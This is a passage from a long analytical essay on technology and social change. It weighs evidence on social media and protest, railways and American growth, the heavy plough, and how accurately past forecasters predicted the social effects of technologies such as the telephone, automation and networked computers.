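Two studies of many countries make the effect on protest more believable. In *Liberation Technology* (2020), Marco Manacorda and Andrea Tesei studied mobile phone coverage and protest across Africa between 1998 and 2012. They used lightning as an instrument for coverage, because it damages phone equipment and so coverage spread more slowly in places with more storms. They found that phones increased protest during economic downturns, when people had more to complain about. Phones made people respond more strongly both to bad economic news and to their neighbours' protests, so information and coordination both seem to have mattered.

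Sergei Guriev, Nikita Melnikov and Ekaterina Zhuravskaya studied trust in government rather than protest. Their 2021 article, *3G Internet and Confidence in Government*, combines Gallup surveys of about 840,000 people in 116 countries with maps of the spread of 3G, the first mobile networks fast enough for video. On average, approval of the government fell as 3G arrived, but only where the government did not censor the internet. The drop was larger where the government censored newspapers and television. In Europe, governing parties lost votes, and among opposition parties only the populist ones gained.

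This looks like the opposite of what happened in Russia, where VK seemed to increase support for the government. The results may differ because the studies measured different things. Guriev and colleagues estimated the effect of getting fast access to the whole internet. Enikolopov and colleagues adjusted for internet access and estimated the added effect of VK, where people mostly shared neutral or friendly posts about politicians. Social media covers too many different things to have a single effect on attitudes. Censorship does not explain the difference in results, because the Russian government made no serious attempt to control online content before 2012.

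### Who went to Tahrir Square

Egypt's uprising began on 25 January 2011 and ended with President Hosni Mubarak's resignation on 11 February. For *Social Media and the Decision to Participate in Political Protest* (2012), Tufekci and Wilson surveyed people who had demonstrated in Cairo's Tahrir Square, starting less than two weeks after he resigned. Their team first stopped people in the street but gave this up after about 100 interviews because of interruptions and nervous respondents. It then asked each person interviewed to suggest others, and ended up with 1,050 usable interviews.

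About half the protesters had used Facebook to communicate about the protests, and 13% had used Twitter. Far more had relied on satellite television (92%) and phones (82%). But social media users were much more likely than others to have come on the first day, and satellite television users were less likely to. The first day matters because it was the hardest to organise. Scholars estimate that some 30,000 people turned out that day, 25 January, which was enough to persuade others that it was worth joining.

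Tufekci and Wilson acknowledge that nobody can tell how representative their sample was. A bigger problem is that everyone in it had protested, so the survey can compare early protesters with late ones but cannot show whether social media made people protest in the first place. Young, committed activists might have used Facebook more and come on the first day anyway.

*Social media in the 2011 Egyptian uprising* (2014) used a Gallup poll that also covered sympathisers who had stayed at home. Using some of the new media was associated with demonstrating, but grievances, free time and personal connections distinguished demonstrators from sympathisers more strongly. This is roughly what Gladwell would have expected, although it too is a correlation, and people may have made some of those connections online.

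### Turning the network off

Egypt's uprising grew after Mubarak tried to end it by cutting off social media. Late on 27 January, his government shut down almost all internet access and mobile phone service, and it did not restore the internet until 2 February. On 28 January, far larger crowds than before overwhelmed the police and occupied Tahrir Square. Protesters evidently did not need Facebook that day, though they may have needed it to start the protests on 25 January.

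Navid Hassanpour, then a graduate student at Yale, argued that the shutdown made the unrest worse because people who had been following events from home, or ignoring them, now had to go out to learn what was happening. He also argued that protesters who could no longer rely on messages about Tahrir Square gathered in their own neighbourhoods, which spread the police more thinly. According to the Benton Institute's *In Unsettled Times, Media Can Be a Call to Action*, he suggested that media of all kinds, including social networks, can make people passive.

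The shutdown's timing and extent make this hard to test. 28 January was a Friday, when large numbers of Egyptians gather for midday prayers, and activists had called for mass protests that day after their success on the 25th. The shutdown covered nearly the whole country, so there was no similar city with a working network for comparison. Other shutdowns had different outcomes. In November 2019 Iran's government cut most internet access for about a week, killed hundreds of protesters and stayed in power. Bangladesh's government cut the internet in July 2024 during student protests over quotas for government jobs and fell within three weeks.

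### Why some governments fell

The youth-led uprisings of 2024 and 2025 renewed talk of social media causing revolutions. Nepal's looks like the clearest case. On 4 September 2025 the government ordered internet providers to block 26 platforms, including Facebook and YouTube, because they had not registered with the authorities. Young people were already angry about corruption and had been sharing videos of politicians' children living in luxury. They protested on 8 September, and police shot and killed many of them. The government lifted the ban that night, but crowds set fire to parliament the next day, and the prime minister, K. P. Sharma Oli, resigned. Activists then debated possible successors on Discord, a chat platform, where a poll favoured Sushila Karki, a former chief justice, who became interim prime minister on 12 September.

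Social media were involved at every stage, in different ways. They spread the videos and helped people organise, and the ban on them was itself a grievance. The shootings may have mattered more than any of these, because the protests became far more destructive afterwards. Nobody can compare Nepalese districts with and without the ban, since it applied to the whole country, and the decisive events took place in Kathmandu.

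Comparing countries is more useful, although the comparison is loose. Young Kenyans organised online against a tax bill in June 2024 and stormed parliament. President William Ruto withdrew the bill but stayed in office. Young Moroccans organised on Discord in the autumn of 2025, and neither the king nor the government fell. In Madagascar a few weeks later, an army unit sided with similar protesters and took power. Bangladesh's prime minister, Sheikh Hasina, fled in August 2024 after army commanders reportedly decided that their soldiers would not fire on the crowds. Egypt's army had also declined to attack the protesters in Tahrir Square.

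Young people used much the same tools in all these countries, so what the soldiers did seems to explain the outcomes better than social media does. Social media can influence soldiers' choices by making crowds larger, since a general may be less willing to fire on a million people than on a thousand. But this effect is indirect, and a government with loyal troops can survive large protests.

### What came afterwards

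Russia's protests did not bring down the government, and they faded after violent clashes in Moscow in May 2012. The authorities then tightened their control of the internet, and Durov lost control of VK in 2014, so Morozov's prediction was more accurate after five years than after one. Cities with more VK users also received less money from the federal government from 2012, which Enikolopov and colleagues interpret as punishment for allowing protests. In a later summary, *Social media and protest participation*, Enikolopov, Makarin and Petrova warn that their results may not apply elsewhere, because the Russian government was unprepared in 2011 and a government that knows what to expect can censor or manipulate a network.

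In Egypt the government did fall. According to *The Power of the Street* (Acemoglu, Hassan and Tahoun, 2014), this began a contest between three groups: the elite around Mubarak's party, the army, and the Muslim Brotherhood, an Islamist movement. None of these groups owed its power to Facebook. The Brotherhood's candidate won the presidency in 2012, the army removed him in 2013, and Abdel Fattah el-Sisi, the general who led the takeover, became president in 2014.

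Acemoglu and colleagues also used share prices to measure what investors expected. When protests in Tahrir Square grew, firms connected to the group in power lost value relative to other firms. Activity on Twitter tended to rise before the protests did, but it had no separate effect on the firms' value. Tweets apparently mattered to investors only as far as they helped bring crowds into the street.

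The Reuters Institute's *Media, Revolution and Politics in Egypt* (2017) concludes that social media "do not make or sustain a revolution", although they support networks of dissent that are harder to suppress than earlier ones. It adds that the state's propaganda also became stronger, partly through the same digital tools but mostly through its control of television. Tunisia, where protesters had used social media in similar ways, adopted a democratic constitution in 2014, but its president suspended parliament in 2021. A technology common to both countries cannot explain why their politics diverged, or why both later moved back towards one-man rule.

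### One person in a hundred

The sociologist Mark Granovetter explained in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (1978) why similar crowds can behave differently. In a threshold model, each person acts once enough others have acted. Someone with a threshold of 0 will riot alone, while someone with a threshold of 1 needs to see one other rioter.

In a hypothetical crowd of 100 people, each person has a threshold, which is the number of others who must be rioting before that person joins in. The thresholds run from 0 to 99. The person with threshold 0 breaks a window, the person with threshold 1 joins in, and those two are enough to bring in the person with threshold 2. This continues until all 100 are rioting. If someone with a threshold of 2 replaced the person with threshold 1, the first window would still break, but nobody else would join in, because everyone else would need to see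 at least two rioters. A reporter would describe the first crowd as a mob and the second as peaceful citizens watching one troublemaker, although 99 of the 100 people are the same.

Granovetter also modeled a crowd of 100 whose thresholds clustered around an average of 25. When the standard deviation of the thresholds is slightly below 12.2, about six people riot. When it is slightly above, nearly everyone does, because there are just enough people with low thresholds to keep the riot growing. A pollster who measured average willingness to riot would find no difference between the two crowds.

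Social media can lower people's thresholds, for example by showing them that their friends are going. Suppose a message lowers one person's threshold by 1. In Granovetter's peaceful crowd, lowering one person's threshold from 2 to 1 raises the number of rioters from one to 100. The same message doesn't change the total in the first crowd, where everyone would have rioted anyway, or in a crowd with one person at 0 and everyone else at 5 or more. As in the imaginary office, the size of the effect depends mostly on how close the group already was to changing.

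In real crowds, people watch their friends more closely than strangers, and Hassanpour's model allows for this. Slee (2011) called it "a kind of Granovetter++" because people in it respond to their neighbours in a network instead of the whole crowd. The Russian data also show some sign of a threshold. Enikolopov and colleagues found no relationship between VK use and protest until about a quarter of a city's population was on the network, and a strong one above that. On average, only 15% of a city's population was on VK, so it may have made no difference in most cities. But they could not use their instrumental variable for this analysis, so the exact threshold is not reliable.

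### Why revolutions surprise people

Protest organisers and police would both like to know people's thresholds. The economist Timur Kuran argued that they usually can't, because people under a repressive government have good reason to lie about their views. He called such lying preference falsification. Someone who hates the government but praises it in public looks the same to neighbours and the secret police as someone who supports it. Each person's silence also makes others think opposition is rare, which keeps them silent too.

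In *Now Out of Never* (1991), Kuran applied this to the 1989 collapse of communism in Eastern Europe. A few months after the Berlin Wall fell, pollsters asked East Germans whether they had expected such a revolution a year earlier. Only 5% said yes, 18% said they had expected it but not so soon, and 76% said it had taken them completely by surprise. East Germans knew their own grievances, but not how many others shared them or how few people had to protest before the rest would join in.

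Kuran thought this also explains why revolutions look inevitable afterwards. Once the old government has gone, people can freely say they hated it, and its former supporters have reason to claim they did too. Historians then find abundant evidence of discontent that nobody could see beforehand. They may identify the causes correctly, but the same discontent could equally have lasted another ten years without a revolution.

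After a successful uprising, journalists can easily find activists who organised on Facebook. Activists in places where nothing happened may have used it just as much, but few people go looking for them, which makes it hard to tell whether Facebook made a difference. Kuran's argument also has a weakness, because hidden preferences can explain almost any outcome. If a revolution occurs, people were hiding their anger, and if it doesn't, either they weren't angry or they are still hiding it. Better polling could help test the idea, but mainly in countries where people feel safe enough to answer honestly.

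### Measuring an average and predicting an event

None of this contradicts the evidence from Russia. Economists can measure how much a network increases protest on average, even if nobody can predict a particular protest.

Suppose a protest in a town needs ten groups to join in sequence, each only if the previous one has. Without a social network, each group has an 80% chance of joining once the previous one has, so the chance that all ten join is 0.8¹⁰, or about 11%. The network raises each group's chance to 85%, and the chance of a protest to 0.85¹⁰, or about 20%. Out of 1,000 towns without the network, about 107 will have a protest, compared with about 197 out of 1,000 similar towns with it. Chance would rarely change that gap of 90 by more than about 30 either way, so an economist with data on all 2,000 towns could be confident that the network increased protest.

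Forecasting a protest in a single town is much harder. Even where people have the network, the best guess is that there will be no protest. That guess will be right about 80% of the time but will miss every protest that happens. To do better, the forecaster would need to know which of the ten groups are ready to join. More data on the average effect would not reveal this, and under a repressive government the groups have reason to hide it.

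Explaining a single protest after it has happened is almost as hard. If the network never prevents a protest, about 107 of the 197 protests in towns with the network would have happened without it. The other 90 or so would not have, but the data don't show which ones they were. An activist from any of the 197 towns could truthfully describe how people organised online, whether or not the protest depended on it. Nobody has a good estimate of how likely Egypt's 2011 uprising was, with or without Facebook.

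## What do tests across many places and societies show?

The studies of the pill and of VKontakte worked because some places got the technology before others. By 1890 railways had reached nearly every part of the United States worth farming, which left no untouched region for comparison. The economist Robert Fogel estimated what the American economy would have looked like in 1890 without railways, and later economists revised his answer. Other researchers have compared regions and societies across continents and thousands of years. Most claims about technology and the social order are that broad, but results at that scale depend heavily on assumptions and patchy data.

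### An America without railways

Before Fogel, few economic historians doubted that railways had been indispensable to American growth, as Davis, himself an economic historian, recalls in a review of Fogel's 1964 book. The evidence looked overwhelming, since boats carried six times as much freight as railways in 1851–52, but by 1889 railways carried five times as much as boats. Fogel (1962) argued in *A Quantitative Approach to the Study of Railroads in American Economic Growth* that such figures prove very little, because if canals and railways offer much the same service, a small difference in price is enough to move nearly all the freight from one to the other. Losing the railways would then cost the country only that small difference.

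Fogel called this cost the "social saving". It is how much more it would have cost to move the farm goods of 1890 between the same places without railways. Much of the calculation depends on the cost of wagon transport. *Amplified Gains from Transportation Infrastructure Investments* (Hornbeck 2025) lists Fogel's rates for carrying a ton one mile: 0.63 cents by rail, 0.49 cents by river and 23.1 cents by wagon. At these rates, hauling a ton of wheat 40 miles by wagon cost $9.24, more than sending it 1,000 miles by train.

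Rivers and canals were a good substitute for long-distance railways, which took farm goods from Midwestern markets such as Chicago to cities in the East and South. Fogel estimated that railways saved only $73 million a year on this trade, or 0.6% of gross national product (GNP), even after he allowed for lost cargoes, slow journeys and frozen canals. Railways mattered more for getting crops from the farm to the market, because they shortened the wagon trip. Fogel assumed that without them farmers would abandon all land more than 40 miles from navigable water, at a cost of $154 million a year in rent, and that farmers elsewhere would pay $94 million more for transport. Adding the long-distance saving brought the total to $321 million, or 2.7% of GNP. He thought new canals could have prevented nearly a third of the farm-to-market loss.

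Fogel regarded his figure as an upper limit, because he assumed shippers would keep sending the same goods between the same places, when they would have found cheaper arrangements. But Davis notes that Fogel sampled 30 of 825 possible long-distance routes, and assumed which way the cheapest shipments would go instead of calculating it. The 2.7% figure also covers only farm goods. The Minneapolis Fed's *railroad redux* gives his figure for railways' whole contribution as at most 5% of output.

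Davis summarises the book as concluding that, without railways, Americans would have reached the income per head of 1 January 1890 three months later, by 31 March. That delay seems too short. If income per head was growing at about 2% a year, three months' growth is 0.5%, which is close to the saving on long-distance trade alone. A loss of 2.7% would have set Americans back about 16 months. Either way, on Fogel's figures railways mostly changed the timing of American growth.

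### Why later estimates are larger

Donaldson and Hornbeck (2016), in *Railroads and American Economic Growth*, replaced Fogel's 40-mile rule with evidence from land values. They found the cheapest freight route between every pair of counties and used it to calculate each county's "market access", which rises when trade with other counties, especially populous ones, becomes cheaper. A new line hundreds of miles away can improve a county's access. This helps isolate the railroads' effect, because companies tended to lay local track where they expected growth anyway, while a distant line has less to do with a county's own prospects.

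Farmland gained value as market access improved, and Donaldson and Hornbeck estimate that removing all railways in 1890 would have cut its total value by 60%. The annual loss would have been 3.2% of GNP, only slightly more than Fogel's figure. But losses measured through farmland value could hardly have been large, since Donaldson and Hornbeck (2013) calculated in an earlier version of the paper that even if all American farmland had become worthless, the annual loss would have been 5.35% of GNP.

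Hornbeck and Rotemberg (2024), in *Growth Off the Rails*, started from manufacturing and estimated a much larger gain from cheaper transport. In the average county, manufacturers spent about 80 cents on materials, labour and capital for every dollar of revenue. Hornbeck and Rotemberg interpret the gap as a sign that manufacturers were producing too little, for example because they used market power to keep prices high or could not borrow enough to expand. If cheaper transport leads a county to make another $100 of goods from $80 of inputs, the country gains $20 on top of any saving on freight. The earlier methods leave this gain out because they assume that extra output is worth exactly what it costs to make.

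This also undermines Fogel's upper limit. He reasoned that people would respond to expensive transport by shipping less, which would reduce the loss. But if they ship less because they produce less, they also lose the surplus on the goods they no longer produce.

| Estimate for 1890 | What it counts | Annual loss without railways |
|---|---|---|
| Fogel | Extra transport costs and abandoned farmland | 2.7% |
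| Donaldson and Hornbeck | Lower farmland values | 3.2% |
| Hornbeck and Rotemberg, same population | Lost surplus of output over its cost | 5.5%, or 8.2% with Fogel's figure added |
| Hornbeck and Rotemberg, smaller population | Lost surplus of output over its cost | 26.7% |

The last figure assumes that without railways people would have left the United States, or never arrived, until those who remained were as well off as they had been with railways. In the model, this makes the population 66% smaller. The estimate therefore describes how much larger railways made the American economy, not how much richer they made Americans. The missing immigrants would presumably have been working somewhere else. If the population stays the same, the loss of surplus is much smaller, but workers' living standards fall by about a third as people crowd onto land near water.

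Hornbeck and Rotemberg think the truth lies between these two cases. For example, they estimate a loss of 14% if the country had gone without its immigrants and their American-born children. They also assume that farms had gaps like those in manufacturing. If farms were efficient, the 26.7% estimate would fall to 16.5%. The 99% range for their main estimate is only 24.7% to 26.9% because it includes uncertainty in measuring the gaps but not uncertainty about these assumptions.

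Their objection to Fogel's upper limit is sound, and railways probably did more for American growth than he thought. Railways also seem harder to replace than he thought, since his extra canals would have avoided only 12% of the loss from removing them in this model. How much more railways did for growth depends mainly on who would have lived in the United States without them, which can't be determined from freight rates. None of these estimates measures a social order, and Hornbeck and Rotemberg leave out the railways' influence on how firms were managed, which is close to what Heilbroner thought machines determine.

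### White's other invention

In his book on the stirrup, Lynn White also argued that the heavy plough opened up the most fertile land in northern Europe, and that growth in population and towns followed. The older plough, the ard, scratched the surface of the soil, which was enough for the light, dry soils of the Mediterranean but not for the wet clay of the north. The heavy plough had a mouldboard, which turned the soil over, buried the weeds and piled the earth into ridges that drained well. Rodney Hilton, in the 1963 review that attacked the book, suggested that growth might instead have led farmers to adopt the plough.

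Nobody has records of which medieval farmers owned heavy ploughs, so Andersen, Jensen and Skovsgaard (2013), in *The Heavy Plough and the Agricultural Revolution in Medieval Europe*, compared regions by their soil. If White was right, regions with fertile clay should have pulled ahead once the heavy plough became common. They date this to around AD 1000, partly because the earliest ridges archaeologists have dated are from about then. Using difference-in-differences on 268 European regions between 500 and 1300, they found that clay regions did pull ahead. Land suited to the potato, which reached Europe only centuries later, had no such advantage.

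The 2013 draft of Andersen, Jensen and Skovsgaard (2016) attributes about 10% of the growth in towns and population in the High Middle Ages to the plough. Skovsgaard (2015), summarising a later draft with the same title, attributes to the plough more than 15% of the new cities founded in Europe between 1000 and 1300, and more than 40% of the new towns in Denmark. The published version puts Denmark first because the data there are better.

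The design answers Hilton's objection, since the clay was there long before the farmers. But fertile clay is much more common in northern Europe than in the south, so anything else that favoured the north after 1000 could produce the same pattern. The comparison between Danish counties is therefore more convincing. The European population figures are also partly guesswork. Even so, White's claim about the plough has held up much better than his claim about the stirrup, although the plough accounts for only an estimated 10% or 15% of urban growth.

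### Ploughs and women's work

The economist Ester Boserup suggested in 1970 that the plough shaped ideas about women. Ploughing takes more upper-body strength than hoeing and is harder to combine with looking after children. It also reduces the need for weeding, which women and children usually did. She argued that men in plough societies therefore worked the fields while women worked at home, and that people came to see this as natural and kept this view after they left farming.

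Alesina, Giuliano and Nunn (2013) matched ethnographers' records of pre-industrial farming with modern surveys in *On the Origins of Gender Roles*. People whose ancestors used ploughs have less equal attitudes about gender roles today, and women among them are less likely to work outside the home, own firms or hold political office. The relationship holds between countries and between ethnic groups living in the same district.

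Societies that already restricted women might have been quicker to take up the plough, so Alesina and colleagues used crops as an instrumental variable. Wheat, barley and rye benefit much more from ploughing than sorghum and millet do, because farmers must prepare a lot of land for them in a short time. The type of cereal that suited a group's ancestral land predicts both its use of the plough and its attitudes today. To rule out other ways that crops could affect attitudes, Alesina and colleagues argue that the two types of cereal are otherwise alike in their yields and uses, and they adjust for temperature, rainfall, soil and slope. But land suited to wheat is often far from land suited to millet, and the two regions may differ in ways that these adjustments don't remove.

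The children of immigrants provide better evidence about how the effect lasts. They grew up in the United States or Europe under the same laws and in the same labour markets as their neighbours. Those with plough-using ancestors still have less equal attitudes about gender, and the women are less likely to work. At least part of the legacy therefore seems to pass from parents to children through beliefs.

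An obvious objection is that Europeans ploughed for thousands of years and now have fairly equal societies. Alesina and colleagues reply that the West is less exceptional than it seems. In 2000 the United States ranked 50th of 156 countries for women's share of national political posts and 47th of 181 for women's participation in the workforce. This only partly answers the objection, because American women's careers changed enormously within about a decade around 1970, while their ancestral history of plough use stayed the same. Such a legacy may help explain why societies differ, but a forecaster cannot use it to predict how quickly one of them will change. In a blog post about the article, Alesina, Giuliano and Nunn warn against concluding that only history matters.

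### Cavalry and large states

*Disentangling the evolutionary drivers of social complexity*, published by Peter Turchin and colleagues in 2022, tests competing explanations for the rise of large, complex states, including the public goods they provided, class struggle and war. It uses Seshat, a databank covering more than 400 past societies from 30 locations around the world. The researchers turned the theories into 17 measurable predictors and tested more than 100,000 combinations of them. The Complexity Science Hub, a research institute in Vienna, reports that the best-supported model combines productive agriculture with new military technologies, notably iron weapons and cavalry in the first millennium BC.

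This is weaker evidence that technology drives history than it looks, because the military variable could reflect either weapons or war. The Complexity Science Hub's *blossoms through time* explains that Turchin and colleagues use military technology as a proxy for the intensity of conflict between societies. A ruler with dangerous neighbours may acquire better weapons and also recruit more tax collectors, in which case war caused both. *Rise of the war machines*, a related study based on Seshat, makes it less likely that states acquired these weapons simply because they were large. It finds that military technology depended on world population, connections between regions and earlier advances such as iron-working and horse riding, while a state's own size and government played no major role. But this finding does not separate the effect of the weapons from the effect of the wars.

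Critics have mainly attacked the way Seshat's researchers turn scattered evidence into numbers. In 2019 Harvey Whitehouse, Turchin and others used the databank to argue in *Nature* that belief in gods who punish wrongdoing appeared only after societies had become complex. Bret Beheim and colleagues then showed that the researchers had counted "unknown" as "absent" in about 60% of the cases. Early societies without writing left few traces of their religion, so such beliefs seemed to begin with large, literate states. When Beheim and colleagues treated the gaps differently, the conclusion reversed. Whitehouse and colleagues retracted the article in 2021, though they later published a revised analysis that defended their main claim. Historians led by Edward Slingerland also complained that research assistants, not specialists, had made many of the entries, often from weak sources.

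This criticism is less damaging to the 2022 study, because weapons and harness survive better than evidence of beliefs. It still has some force, because large, literate empires leave more texts and attract more archaeologists, so researchers are more likely to find out that they had a particular weapon. That alone could make big states look better armed than small ones.

Other studies provide limited confirmation because most use the same data. In *The two types of society*, Miranda and Freeman applied a different statistical method to Seshat data and largely replicated earlier patterns, but any errors in the data would have affected both analyses. Six of the eight quantitative studies of social complexity counted in *Cliodynamics in indexed scientific literature (2003–2026)*, a review of mathematical and statistical work on history, draw on Seshat.

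### Finding effects in random noise

Zhao objects to using distance from Mainz because neighbouring places resemble each other. The same objection applies to many studies of the distant past, as the economist Morgan Kelly argued in *The Standard Errors of Persistence* (2019). Standard statistical tests treat each place as a separate piece of evidence, so they can greatly exaggerate how much evidence there is.

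Suppose that 200 districts lie in ten valleys, with 20 in each, and that everyone in a valley shares the same customs. One coin toss per valley decides whether its people's ancestors used ploughs, and a second decides whether its people now disapprove of working wives, so the two traits are unrelated. If the two tosses match in six valleys, they match in 120 of the 200 districts. In a test that treats the districts as independent, the expected number is about 100, and the chance of a gap that large is under 1%. The tosses will match in exactly five valleys only about a quarter of the time. The rest of the time, the researcher will find a "significant" relationship, positive or negative, where none exists.

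Kelly examined 27 studies from leading journals that linked modern outcomes to the distant past. He replaced the historical cause in each study with random noise in which nearby points had similar values. In most of the studies, such noise often fitted the modern outcome better than the real historical data did. When he replaced the modern outcome with noise instead, the historical variable often still appeared to explain it.

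This means the evidence is often much weaker than the published tests suggest, though it does not prove any particular finding false. Among the plough studies, comparisons between ethnic groups in the same district are less vulnerable than comparisons between countries. The sample of immigrants' children is effectively smaller than it looks, because their families came from a limited number of countries, many of them neighbours. Europe's clay regions also lie close together, and one check with potatoes is a poor substitute for thousands of simulations with noise. Turchin and colleagues' model includes terms for the influence of neighbours and for shared cultural history, which helps if those terms correctly describe the resemblance between societies.

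### The methods compared

Reconstructing a saddle nearly settles a small question, but methods for studying whole societies give much less certain answers.

| Method | What it can show | What it misses | Scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dating and sources (stirrups in graves) | Whether a technology came before its supposed effect, and how common it was | Whether it caused the effect | One region over centuries |
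| Comparison (printing in China and Europe) | That a technology was not sufficient, or not necessary | How much it raised the odds, given other differences between the societies | Whole societies |
| Reconstruction (Roman saddles) | What a device physically allows | Whether people used it that way, and what followed | A single user |
| Natural experiment (consent laws for the pill) | The average effect of getting a technology, or getting it sooner | Changes that reached everyone at once | Towns or states within one society |
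| Counterfactual accounting (railways) | The economic cost of doing without a technology, under stated assumptions | Politics, family life and belief | A national economy in one year |
| Many-society data (ploughs, Seshat) | Which patterns recur, and which theories fit them best | Errors from poor records, and from treating neighbours as independent | Continents over centuries or millennia |

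## How well have past forecasters foreseen social effects?

Researchers who study the stirrup or the pill already know what happened next, which makes it easy to find causes that look obvious. A harder test is to check forecasts people made while a technology was new. *The accuracy of technological forecasts, 1890–1940* (Wise, 1976) does this for predictions by Americans. Fewer than half had come true or were coming true. Predictions about the effects of technology were significantly less accurate than predictions about the technology itself. Experts did little better than anyone else, and predictions that things would stay the same were right about as often as predictions of change.

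Forecasters have predicted technologies better than their social effects, partly for a logical reason. A forecast that videophones will empty offices assumes that videophones will exist, so it can't be more likely to come true than a forecast that they will exist. But forecasters also got the effects wrong when the technology did arrive.

### The telephone

In 1983 the political scientist Ithiel de Sola Pool published a review of early predictions about the telephone. According to *Forecasting the Internet* (Book and Frontani 2002), he found that the best ones came from the few people who considered the technology and the market together. Alexander Graham Bell was one of them. In 1878, when most telephones joined two fixed points, he wrote to the organisers of a British telephone company about wires running from homes, shops and factories to a central office, which would connect any two of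 them on request. He was right that people would pay for this service. Journalists and reformers, unlike the police and the telephone's developers, predicted that the telephone would defeat crime, but criminals could use it too.

Pool also noticed that the telephone had opposite effects on cities. It made skyscrapers more practical, because firms on the upper floors no longer needed messengers running up and down all day, but it also let firms and families move out to the suburbs. A forecaster who predicted only one of these effects would have been right about it, but would have had a poor idea of how cities were changing.

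The industry itself misjudged how people would use the telephone. Fischer (1990), in *"Gardez le contact!"*, a history of American telephone advertising, found that promoters expected people to use it like the telegraph, for short practical messages. The telegraph was the obvious analogy, but it was a much better guide to the technology than to why people would want to talk. A manager who surveyed calls in 1909 found that 30% were "idle gossip", lasting seven and a half minutes on average, and he disapproved (Smithsonian Magazine). It took the companies years to see that they could make money from gossip. Fischer credits users with this change, and in his later book, *America Calling*, he concluded that Americans had mostly used the telephone to do more of what they already did.

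Book and Frontani used Pool's approach to catalogue 244 predictions about the internet from 1993 to 1995, many of them from the *New York Times* and *Wired*. Many were about how information would change democracy, the economy and relations between countries. Predictions of this kind did worst in Wise's study. They also cite an experiment in which secondary-school pupils were as likely as industry experts and academics to foresee whether a technology would succeed.

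### Ogburn's inventions

The sociologist William Ogburn tried to forecast social effects more systematically. In 1937 he led a study for the US government, *Technological Trends and National Policy*, which picked 13 inventions as likely to matter soon. Television, plastics, synthetic rubber and air conditioning were good choices, but petrol made from coal and "tray agriculture" (growing crops in tanks of liquid) were not. The study missed nuclear energy, radar, antibiotics, the jet engine and the electronic computer, all of which were working within ten years.

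Its most impressive social forecast was Ogburn's warning that the mechanical cotton picker could put Black farm workers in the South out of work and send them to northern cities. The picker spread after the Second World War, and millions did move north. Ogburn had some advantages, since a working prototype already existed and everyone knew who picked cotton by hand. But he may have been right partly by luck, because the machine may not have been the main reason workers left cotton picking. In 1986 the economists Willis Peterson and Yoav Kislev attributed more than three-quarters of the decline in hand-picking to better wages elsewhere, which drew workers off the land, and the rest to factors such as cheaper machines.

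In *The Social Effects of Aviation* (1946), Ogburn went through 21 areas of life, from the family and religion to mining and diplomacy. A list that long is hard to score, because cheap flights were bound to affect most of those areas a little. A government would have needed to know which effects would be large. For example, aircraft replaced ocean liners as the usual way to cross the Atlantic but left most churches much as they were. Caslon Analytics' *forecasting*, an overview of the field, rates predictions of technologies' effects as even poorer than predictions of the technologies themselves, as Wise did.

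### Automation and leisure

The best-known forecasts from the Cold War are in *The Year 2000* (1967), by Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener of the Hudson Institute, an American think tank. They listed 100 innovations they considered very likely by the end of the century. Muehlhauser (2016), in *Evaluation of some technology forecasts from "The Year 2000"*, reports that a panel of eight experts later judged about 45% of them accurate. The panel gave high marks to cheap worldwide communication and the business use of computers, and low marks to human hibernation and mining with nuclear explosives. Muehlhauser thinks Kahn and Wiener expected 90–95% to come true, which would make them extremely overconfident, although their wording is ambiguous.

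*What Can Past Technology Forecasts Tell Us About the Future?* (Albright, 2002), the study that assembled the panel, found that about 80% of the forecasts about computers and communications were correct, compared with 50% or less in every other field. The most likely reason is that computing power kept getting cheaper at a fairly steady rate, so forecasters could succeed by extending that trend, whereas hibernation had no such trend to extend.

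Forecasts of leisure were much less accurate. Kahn and Wiener described a leisure-oriented America in which people would work about 1,100 hours a year, with four-day weeks and thirteen weeks of holiday. In 2000 the average American worker worked about 1,800. IHPST Review's *The Automation That Never Arrived* blames technological determinism, because forecasters extended the technical trend and assumed that social life would follow. A more specific explanation is that higher productivity can bring more goods or more free time, and the technology doesn't determine which. German workers had much the same machines in 2000 and worked fewer than 1,500 hours.

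Housework is a similar case. In 1974 the sociologist Joann Vanek found that American housewives without paid jobs had spent about 52 hours a week on housework in the 1920s and 55 in the 1960s, although many had acquired washing machines and vacuum cleaners in between. Standards had risen over the same period. Women's hours of housework fell steeply after 1965, when more women took jobs and men began to do more at home, so the appliances may have helped once women had another use for the time.

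Other forecasters expected automation to bring unemployment instead of leisure. In 1964 a committee of well-known academics and activists warned President Lyndon Johnson, in the memorandum *The Triple Revolution*, that computers and automatic machinery were breaking the link between jobs and incomes. Unemployment was then a little over 5%, but two years later it was below 4% because growing demand had led employers to hire more people.

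### Scoring a forecast from the printing press

In *The Information Age and the Printing Press* (1998), James Dewar of RAND, the American research organisation, openly used history to forecast the effects of networked computers, as many writers on AI now do for AI. He argued that the printing press was the first true "one-to-many" medium, that networked computers were the first true "many-to-many" one, and that nothing in between was comparable. He concluded that networks should change society about as much as the press had. He relied mainly on Eisenstein for the effects of the press. He spent four weeks on the exercise and called it "speculation of the highest order".

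| Dewar's claim | What happened | Score |
|---|---|---|
| By 2010 about 50% of US households would have a computer and 30% would be online | 76.7% and 71.1% | Much too low |
| By 2010 a portable computer would match a supercomputer of the late 1990s | A good laptop matched the slowest of the world's 500 fastest machines of 1998, but not the leaders | Roughly right |
| Copyright would not work on networks | Sales of recorded music fell by about 40% by 2014, then licensed streaming took them past their old peak, before inflation | Right at first, then wrong |
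| Societies should leave the internet unregulated, because those that regulated printing fell behind | China censored the internet heavily and still built some of the world's largest internet companies | Doubtful |
| Unintended consequences would dominate | There is no agreed way to count them | Can't be scored |
| Changes would be as dramatic as those that followed printing, but might take decades to see clearly | Less than 30 years have passed | Can't be scored yet |

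The household figures for 2010 come from the U.S. Census Bureau. Dewar called his projections deliberately conservative, but the share of households online was more than twice what he projected. He was about right on the machines but greatly underestimated how quickly people would adopt them.

None of the first three claims in the table depended much on the analogy with the printing press. Dewar based the household figures on current ownership and growth, and checked them against telephones, televisions and video recorders. He based the claim about copyright mostly on an argument by the writer John Perry Barlow about digital copying. The last three claims did come from the analogy, but two of them are so loosely worded that it is hard to imagine what would have counted against them in 2010, or would now.

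His advice on regulation was more definite, but his own examples don't support it very well. He attributed China's lack of a printing revolution to its thousands of characters, and Korea's to scholars who kept using Chinese script after the king had given them an alphabet. Neither involves regulation. He also thought that Islamic empires had suppressed the press, but Schwartz later failed to find the decree that supposedly banned it. His remaining example, the contrast between Catholic censorship of science in Europe and the freedom of Dutch printers, is reasonable, but one example is not much to base internet policy on.

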